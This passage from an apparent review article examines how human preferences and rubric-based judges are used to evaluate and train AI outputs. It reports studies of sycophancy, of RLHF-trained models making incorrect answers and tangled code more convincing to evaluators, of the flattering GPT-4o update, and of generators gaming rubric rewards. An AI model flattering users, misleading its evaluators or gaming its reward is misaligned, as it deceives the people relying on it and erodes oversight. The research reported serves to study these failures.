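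Most of the models' interest ratings also closely tracked their difficulty ratings. The $R^2$ between each person's interest and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47. For the reasoning models it was 0.9 or more, and only two of the twelve models were below 0.8. A tutoring program that relied on such a model to choose interesting problems could easily give a student the hardest ones instead.

In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how important various reasons, such as a simple and elegant statement, were for finding a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even across 50 attempts.

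For open-ended generation, the most worrying result concerns problems written by language models. Participants found these reasonably interesting, with average ratings between 59 and 63 out of 100 for each of the three models. But the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which could be due to chance. Judges that did well on human-written problems did no better on these. A program that proposes its own problems needs a judge for problems like these, so a developer shouldn't rely on a test that used human-written ones.

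### Citations as a sign of scientific interest

Scientists cite work they find worth building on, so citations can serve as preference data for research ideas. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to build 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had many more citations. They trained language models to read the titles and abstracts, reason in writing, and predict which paper had more citations, rewarding correct answers.

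The model got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

| Test pairs | 30B model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
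| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a strong general model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024. With 1,000 test pairs, that is too close to the trained model's 82.7% to call either one better. Training brought a much smaller model up to the same level, which is useful if a developer needs millions of judgements, but there's no sign that it taught the model taste that general models lack.

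Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper or feel obliged to mention it. A dull but convenient dataset can collect thousands of citations, and a brilliant idea may get few for decades. Citations also depend on fame and fashion. Tong and colleagues reduced their influence by testing pairs linked to the same academic and pairs on very similar topics, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. The success with review scores is also encouraging, because the reviewers didn't know how often the papers would be cited. But reviewers and citing authors belong to the same community and may share its habits.

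Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to train a generator of research ideas, rewarding each idea according to its win rate within a group. Given a recent paper, the trained 30B generator proposed a better follow-up than its untrained version 81.5% of the time, according to a majority vote of three other language models. No scientist compared the ideas and nobody carried them out, so the result doesn't show whether the ideas would turn out well.

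A control experiment suggests that citations contributed only part of the improvement. When the rewards came from an ordinary language model not trained on citations, the resulting ideas beat the untrained generator's 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain over 50% may therefore come from training the generator to produce ideas that language models in general rate highly.

### Whether taste is shared or personal

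A single score for interest makes sense only if people largely agree on what is interesting, and Gangloff's results for theorems suggest that they do. The three signs of interest in Mathlib rarely marked the same theorems, but the theorems they marked were of similar kinds. One set of weights shared across all three achieved 91% to 99% of the above-chance accuracy of separate weights. Gangloff found no sign that algebraists, probabilists and other specialists needed different weights.

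Individual mathematicians differ in taste. Gangloff also studied which results authors chose to state in the introductions to their papers, and estimated each author's departure from the shared weights twice, using a different half of the papers each time. The two estimates agreed four to six times as closely as estimates from random sets of papers in the same field. The differences in taste were therefore stable, but small compared with what authors had in common.

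Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn such tastes from very few judgements. A language model first rates research proposals on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth. If $x$ is the difference between two proposals' ratings, the preference score for researcher $u$ is

$$U_u = (w_{\text{pop}} + \Delta w_u) \cdot x + \text{rules}$$

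where $w_{\text{pop}}$ contains weights for researchers in general and $\Delta w_u$ is the individual's departure from them. The rules cover judgements that depend on context, and some of them are specific to the researcher. A positive score means that the researcher should prefer the first proposal.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for fitting and 10 for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders, and confident choices had more weight in the accuracy score. The general model scored 0.680 with no personal information. Adjusting the weights for each researcher left the score at 0.679, and adding personal rules raised it to 0.693. With 70 test comparisons, that gain is about one extra correct answer. Starting from a different general model made a far bigger difference, with scores as low as 0.583 after the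 same personal fitting.

The researchers had different tastes. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, and the personal rules captured more of these conflicts than the adjusted weights alone. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to learn much more.

Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers browse proposals over several rounds. The study compared a ranking based on an explicit model of each user's taste with one from the same language model, which had the user's history in its prompt. When the rankings disagreed and users showed more interest in one proposal than the other, users favoured the taste model's choice 68% of the time. This supports fitting an explicit model of taste over putting a user's history in a prompt. The comparison doesn't measure the value of personalisation, because both rankings were personalised.

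### Is human interest the right guide?

All of these methods use human interest as the goal. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that human interest may be the wrong goal for a program that is supposed to keep improving itself. People and artificial learners know different things and learn in different ways, so a task that would teach a person a great deal may teach the program nothing, and vice versa. A language model's estimate of what people find interesting also contains no direct information about what another program, or even the model itself, is about to learn. The estimate may be least reliable in areas that people haven't explored, where a discovery would be most valuable.

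They instead propose predicting the learner's own future compression progress. Fitting a model to do this directly is hard because each label requires a full round of training, it is hard to tell which example caused an improvement, and the right answer changes as the learner improves. They therefore look for a general rule, using the length of the shortest program that can reproduce some data within a given number of computing steps. Each drop in that length as the step limit rises represents a breakthrough by the learner. They prove that the expected amount of further progress shrinks exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough.

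The rule fits common sense, since a subject that has yielded nothing new for a long time probably won't start now. But the tests covered three very simple kinds of computing system, and choosing between two research proposals is a very different task.

Hughes and colleagues had already given reasons to keep people as the main observers. Developers want outputs that are valuable to people, and human interest narrows an otherwise hopeless search. There is also a safety argument, because a system with a much larger memory than ours could keep producing things that are novel and learnable to it long after people have lost track of what it is doing. If human observers set the standard, the system has to remain understandable to them.

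The objection is weak for stories and pictures, because they are meant to interest people. It is stronger when a program chooses what to practise, because the developer can then check what the program learned. OMNI's sampling rule already combines the two views by using learning progress from the agent's own record together with a language model's labels, which come from human writing. In Crafter, this combination worked better than learning progress alone.

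## When people choose something other than what they value

Premise 7, the last in the argument for replacing hand-written metrics, is that people choose what they value. Pairwise accuracy can't test this, because if people tend to pick the more confident of two wrong answers, a model that does the same is scored as correct.

### Quick choices, considered choices and consequences

Suppose someone compares two recipes for lemon cake. At first glance they prefer the one with the more appetising description. On a second reading they notice that it gives no oven temperature, and they switch to the other. After baking and eating the cake, they may regret switching. The first judgement is a quick choice, the second a considered one, and the third reflects satisfaction with the consequences. A preference model learns whichever of these judgements it was trained on.

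Most datasets record quick choices. To measure considered choices, researchers can give people more time, sources to consult and a way to run code, or ask them to look for errors before they judge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers check chatbot answers for errors and then rate their quality, while another group only rated quality. The first group's ratings followed the errors more closely.

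Measuring an output's consequences means waiting until someone has used it, which is slow and expensive. Upvotes on stories mostly reflect quick choices, while citations of research come closer to measuring consequences.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether confident wording hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and told the models to sound unsure of the topic or to sound authoritative. Crowd workers who couldn't see these instructions marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that the crowd workers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong.

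| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did when answers were cautious, but less than a tenth as often when answers were authoritative. The researchers' percentages match counts of only 6, 12 and 14 wrong answers in groups of about 50 to 60, so the true error rates are uncertain, but the gap between 2% and 25% is too wide to be due to chance.

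The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

A separate group rated the answers' quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. This doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, though, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. A preference model fitted to such ratings would learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

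### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its causes in 15,000 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset of human choices. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and predicted people's choices from those features. The predictions were correct for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

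Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people chose. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

Sharma and colleagues then produced two kinds of answer to users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed. They picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, so these were unusually convincing. The preference model used in training Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 chatbot, usually favoured the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

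Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They apparently couldn't tell which answer was right, and collecting more choices from people in the same position would not fix that.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that human preference for agreement is weaker and more selective than the word "sycophancy" implies. It examined three collections of preference data and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets, again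 by small margins. A small bias can still matter if a developer optimises hard for the learned score.

Sycophancy also affects language models used to judge creative work. In another of Sharma and colleagues' tests, five chatbots commented on poems, arguments and maths solutions. Their comments were more positive when the user said they liked or had written the piece, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Anyone who asks a chatbot to judge a story should therefore avoid saying who wrote it or whether they like it.

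### Training that raises approval without raising correctness

A generator that can't make its answers more correct may still learn to make them more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests.

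Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it raised people's approval. The table shows this rise, how often evaluators misjudged an output, and how often they approved an incorrect one.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Incorrect outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
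| Reading, model of votes on general chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a person can read perhaps a fifth of that in three minutes. Even before the model's training, the evaluators did little better than guessing. In the programming task, some incorrect programs from the trained model passed every test the students wrote. These programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

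Adding evaluators helps only while each one is right more often than not. Suppose five evaluators judge each incorrect answer independently and the majority decides. At the first row's approval rates, the majority would approve 33% of incorrect answers before training, compared with 41% for a single evaluator. After training, it would approve 77%, compared with 65% for a single evaluator.

Researchers dispute how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. The generator therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, while persuasive arguments still earned rewards. When Chandna and colleagues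 reran the second setting with full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage imitates real people, who don't have time to check long articles. Even if both points are right, the reading task is not typical of training in which the generator has the information it needs.

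The critics didn't repeat the human study, and they doubted that similar cuts could account for most of the effect in programming. So the evaluators did make mistakes, even if the outputs that caused them came from flawed training. This shows that approval can rise even when correctness doesn't, but the size of the effect under ordinary training is unknown.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

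Some outputs are hard to judge even on a careful reading, because their value depends on what happens later. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea for an experiment on language models. People had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had written 24. Each participant received an idea at random within a preferred topic, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper.

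Expert reviewers had already scored the written ideas from 1 to 10. Other experts from a similar population then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
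| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started significantly ahead of the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores then fell significantly more. They finished behind, though that gap is not significant when each idea counts once.

Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Those who saw the results could notice that it hardly beat a simpler one, cost too much to run or lacked proper comparisons. Some AI ideas had also earned credit for ambitious plans. Six of them proposed human evaluations, which the participants replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding these six didn't change the main result.

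Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. A preference model that perfectly predicted the scores given before execution would therefore have been a poor guide to which projects turned out well. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of ideas from current models, though its evidence about the reviewers is more lasting. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past experiments, so that they predict results instead of preferences.

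### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but does not estimate how much the ratings contributed.

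OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the standard pre-release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over such qualitative doubts even when the numbers look good.

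OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would make the reward depend more on how responses affect users later, though OpenAI didn't explain there how to measure those effects. Long-term satisfaction may also be misleading, because someone who follows flattering advice about a quarrel may never learn that better advice would have saved the friendship.

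### Public rankings built from votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and reports them on the scale used for chess ratings. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91%. The ranking became influential enough that developers advertised their scores. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes Meta's April 2025 announcement of its Llama 4 models, which gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of those models.

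That version was not the one Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The votes LMArena then published showed that the model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the company had labelled the model experimental and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. AI News reports that the released version ranked below several older rivals when tested.

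Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can gain from luck alone. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%.

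LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and notes that it disappears as new votes arrive. The gains of 50 points or more in Singh and colleagues' simulation depend on how much they assumed the variants would differ. LMArena nevertheless promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the resulting model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

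Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a model that really is better at winning votes. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to find the variant people like best, while Singh and colleagues call this overfitting to the site. Which side is right depends largely on premise 7, because if votes measured what people value, a model tuned to win them would be a better model.

Singh and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against this. Training a model partly on data from the site raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on an automatic test with prompts similar to the site's, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model, not people, judged that test.

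LMArena also publishes scores adjusted for style, using the method that Stiennon and colleagues applied to the length of summaries. It adds measurable features of the two answers, $z_A$ and $z_B$, such as their length and their number of headings and lists, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Fitting estimates the weights $\gamma$ along with the scores. Suppose model A gives longer answers than model B and wins 60% of votes against it, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If the extra length alone would give A 55% of votes, it accounts for 0.20 of the gap. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to a 55% win rate between answers of equal length.

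This adjustment covers only the features someone chose to count, so a correction for length and lists would leave the effect of flattery in place. It can also remove credit for real quality, since a numbered list is often the clearest way to give instructions. A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether people chose the list because it was useful or because it looked thorough.

### Preferences and values

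In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that preferences do not adequately represent values, even when people choose carefully. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons. One reader may prefer a sad ending because it is honest and another because it is surprising, and a preference model could not predict from their identical choices where they will differ next.

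Some values may also have no common scale. A reader choosing between a funny story and a profound one will pick something, but that doesn't mean one has more of a single quantity called quality. Preferring an output also doesn't make the preference a good one to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on. A program that edits manuscripts, for example, might have to point out a dull chapter even though the author would prefer praise.

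The strongest reply is that comparisons by informed judges are still the best evidence available. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. A claim that a story is better than readers' choices suggest needs evidence, usually the judgement of someone who read more carefully or knew more. The corrections in the studies above came mostly from better-informed people, such as researchers who checked the facts and reviewers who had seen the results. The objection also doesn't favour hand-written metrics, because they depend on their designers' preferences.

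The reply applies to informed comparisons, not to quick votes by strangers. Even then it only partly answers the objection, because well-informed judges can share a prejudice, and no amount of information will put humour and depth on one scale. A developer can address the second problem by asking judges separately which story is funnier and which is more profound.

### When choices tracked value

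Choices were most reliable when errors were easy to see. Hosking and colleagues found that workers agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). In Sharma and colleagues' test, people preferred the truth most reliably on the easiest misconceptions.

More time helps only if people can use it to find out what they need to know. In Wen and colleagues' study, students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes. People also could not learn enough from three minutes with a long passage, or from a few minutes of looking up an unfamiliar subject with a search engine.

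Expertise helped OpenAI's testers, who had the evidence in front of them, but it didn't make up for the evidence that Si and colleagues' expert reviewers lacked. Their scores for ideas on paper did little to predict how the finished projects would fare. When judges can't see the relevant evidence in the output, a developer needs at least some judgements from people who know the consequences.

Premise 7 is therefore weakest for outputs whose faults stay hidden until someone checks or uses them, such as research ideas and factual answers. It is probably more reliable for short stories and pictures, because people can see the whole work and much of its purpose is to be enjoyed. But none of these experiments tested stories or pictures, and someone who compares dozens of stories in an afternoon may choose one with a striking first paragraph over one with a good plot. A developer could check for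 this by having some readers reread both stories a week later and choose again.

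## Written criteria applied by a model

A preference model can predict which of two stories readers will choose, but its score comes without a reason. Since 2025, many developers have gone back to written criteria and had a language model decide whether an output meets them. They call a list of these criteria, usually weighted, a rubric.

A rubric lies between a hand-written metric and a preference model. Anyone can read its criteria, delete one or change its weight, as they can with Birkhoff's formula. But no formula can determine whether a story's ending follows from earlier events. That judgement depends on what the language model applying the rubric learned from data, which usually includes people's preferences.

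### How a rubric produces a score

In the simplest version, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the total, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here is a small rubric for the story about the stolen bicycle, applied to two stories.

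| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft sets the plot in motion | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The ending follows from earlier events | 3 | Yes | No |
| Each character has a distinct way of speaking | 2 | Yes | No |
| A surprise makes sense in hindsight | 3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

If the designer drops the criterion about the ending, story A scores 4/7, or 0.57, and story B scores 5/7, or 0.71, so B now wins. Dropping the first criterion wouldn't change the order, because both stories meet it.

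The wording of criteria matters as much as their weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) accepts a criterion that an email "includes a decline" and proposes another time, but rejects one that a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed", because the judge would have to decide what counts as clear or detailed enough. Creativity is hard to define that precisely. A 100-point essay rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) allows only two scores for creative content, 10 for yes and 0 for no.

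Language models also apply some criteria more reliably than others. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models agreed with the majority of experts 78% to 84% of the time about which research plan better addressed its requirements, but only 50% to 66% about which was clearer to execute. Rewriting a rubric may not help, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made machine judges agree more with one another but not with people.

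### Deriving criteria from people's choices

A designer can also infer criteria from pairwise judgements instead of guessing them. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) did this for text by having a language model propose criteria that explained individual choices, then selecting a small set that covered most of them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applied the idea to images, using a model that accepts both images and text.

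For each labelled pair, the model sees which image people chose and proposes five candidate rubrics to explain the choice. In a separate step, a judge compares the two images using each rubric. If its verdict doesn't match the human choice, the model revises the rubric, discarding it if it keeps failing. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one, which the judge uses on new pairs. The method needs only a few labelled pairs because it doesn't retrain the judge.

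Reproducing one choice is a weak test, since a rubric could pass by mentioning an irrelevant detail such as a blue background. *PReMISE* (2026) instead checks each criterion on many pairs and keeps it only if the preferred response scores higher in a large enough share of them. Length, for example, may differ in most pairs but favour the preferred response in only half of them. With 100 pairs and a cut-off of 60%, a criterion unrelated to people's preferences would pass about 3% of the time.

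The table shows pairwise accuracy on two collections of human choices between generated images. HPSv3 is a later version of the Human Preference Score.

| Evaluator | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (scalar) | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore (scalar) | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 (scalar) | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without → with rubric | 67.2% → 70.2% | 57.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-5, without → with rubric | 72.4% → 76.1% | 70.5% → 74.7% |
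| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without → with rubric | 76.6% → 78.3% | 75.1% → 78.9% |

The rubric helped every judge, but the choice of judge mattered more. On MM-RewardBench2, Gemini was already 15 points ahead of the scalar model HPSv3 without a rubric, and the rubric added 4 more. HPSv3 still beat GPT-5 and Qwen on HPDv3, which comes from the same project as HPSv3, even when those judges used their rubrics.

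Rubrics also reduced the judges' tendency to favour an image because of its position. Their results in the two orders differed by 30 to 35 points without a rubric, 28 to 32 with one that the model wrote unaided, and about 9 or 10 with rubrics written with human guidance.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* then used the rubric judge to train the image generator FLUX, whose score on GenEval rose from 0.66 to 0.80. GenEval automatically tests whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, so the higher score doesn't show that people preferred the new pictures.

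Criteria seem to work best when the judge compares two outputs on each criterion. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge predicting which of two pieces of code people preferred was 47.5% accurate when it scored each piece separately and 61.8% accurate when it compared them. That is only 1.4 points better than a judge without criteria. Further changes, including removing criteria whose verdicts depended on the order of the two pieces, raised accuracy to 66.3%.

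There is less evidence of a benefit for fiction. On the fiction pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, the two criteria-writing judges from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* scored 58.3% and 60.9%. Claude 4 Opus, used as an ordinary prompted judge, scored 60.1%.

Adding named features can also make a preference model easier to interpret. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four to models that predict choices between chatbot answers: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, none of the ten models reached 0.74 without these features, and the best reached 0.84 with them. However, the rest of the preference score came from a network's internal representation of the text. The named features also had weak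 effects on their own and influenced the preference score mainly in combination, so checking them one at a time could miss a bias.

### Training writers on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early study of training with rubrics, using medical and scientific questions. On a medical benchmark, models trained with rubric rewards scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge's overall ratings. A language model also graded that benchmark using rubrics, so training and evaluation used the same kind of scoring.

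*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu et al., 2026) builds a rubric from each writing request, without preference pairs. A language model lists 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, then merges them into 5 to 8 and describes what each level of success looks like. The generator reads the rubric before it writes, and a judge uses the same rubric to score the result. A small model learns to write rubrics for new requests, so users don't have to write them.

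On WritingBench, a general writing test, this raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.681 to 0.863. With rubrics that a language model wrote in a single step, the score was 0.097 lower, so the extra steps helped by this measure. But a machine judge gave these scores, and WritingBench also grades each text against criteria written for its request. Zhao and colleagues had four experts assess the writers too, but the scores above don't use those assessments. Some of the gain may come from giving the generator a list of requirements before it starts, which could help even an untrained model.

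### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the generator improves. Once every output meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects which outputs training favours. The generator may also learn to satisfy the judge without writing better. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a model on short fiction with a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve.

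Their alternative adds one criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. A frozen copy of the original model compares stories on each criterion, and each story's reward depends on its win rate within the group. This method continued to improve the model for more than 1,000 steps. However, the fixed-rubric method scores stories separately, so part of the gain may come from comparing stories rather than from adding criteria gradually.

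Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replace only the criteria that no longer distinguish between outputs. They trained a model to write video scripts, eight at a time for each request. When all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, another language model looks for remaining differences between them and writes a replacement. In one case, all eight scripts contained the requested elements, so the new criterion was whether the plot explained its supernatural events. One script scored zero on this because it described the ghost as a fear of failure and left the haunting unexplained.

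Replacements that penalised a flaw worked better than ones that rewarded a desirable quality, averaging 75.8 out of 100 compared with 74.0. Tian and colleagues suggest that naming a flaw leaves the writer free to fix it in different ways.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also changes how the judge scores each criterion and how the scores combine. If a generator starts inventing statistics, for instance, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower its average score, but a separate penalty can reduce its reward substantially. Every five training steps, an automated designer reviews recent outputs and proposes changes to the reward. It tests the proposals on those outputs and keeps the current reward if none is an improvement.

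The table compares the results and who judged them.

| Method and task | Comparison | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Curriculum RL, fiction | Untrained model | Won 73.9%; fixed rubric won 57.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Rubric Curriculum RL, fiction | Untrained model | Won 70.5% | People |
| RARE, video scripts | Fixed rubrics | 75.8 against 72.0 | GPT-5.4 |
| RARE, video scripts | Fixed rubrics | 38 wins, 13 losses, 9 undecided | Five doctoral students |
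| EvoRS, writing | Fixed rubrics | 57.0 against 56.5 | Three language models |
| EvoRS, role-play | Fixed rubrics | 65.7 against 60.0 | Three language models |

RARE has the best evidence that changing a rubric helps, because people compared its scripts directly with those produced using a fixed rubric. But the judges were students of computer science, not screenwriting, and they compared only 60 pairs. The human evaluation of Rubric Curriculum RL is also encouraging, but it doesn't separate the benefit of changing the criteria from the benefit of training itself.

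The EvoRS results depend entirely on machine judges. The gain on writing is only half a point, while the gain on role-play is much larger. When Li and colleagues used the final version of the reward from the start of training, the role-play score was only 60.6, so changing the reward during training seems to have mattered more than the final rubric.

### What nobody wrote down

Supporters of rubrics argue that an explicit standard is easier to correct. A developer who notices that a rubric favours long stories can find the criterion responsible, whereas a scalar model's bias towards length is hidden among billions of parameters. The model that applies the rubric may still have hidden biases. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) objects that a rubric fixes its dimensions in advance, although a creative work may be good in a way its evaluator never anticipated.

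Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an incomplete rubric can distort training, though their tasks were medical and scientific. They trained a model on medical questions, using a judge that applied the rubrics fairly accurately. Three other language models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. These three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they could not.

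After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding faults. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. All the judges were machines, but machine judges' usual bias towards length can't explain why they preferred the shorter answers.

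A story rubric could fail in the same way. A generator might learn to include a twist, a vivid smell and a change of heart in every story, and a judge could mark all three criteria as met even if nobody enjoys the story.

A weaker judge makes gaming even easier. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a generator with one, the share of newly earned credit that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Most commonly, the weaker judge erred by giving credit for a criterion when the output met only one of its two requirements. *Rubric Dropout* tries to limit gaming by leaving out random criteria during training, and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new ones when comparisons between outputs reveal a fault.

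In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preference can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields for 42 tasks, such as predicting which stories won upvotes or awards. For each task, they compared a predictor limited to written criteria and simple programs against a model that also learned from the texts themselves.

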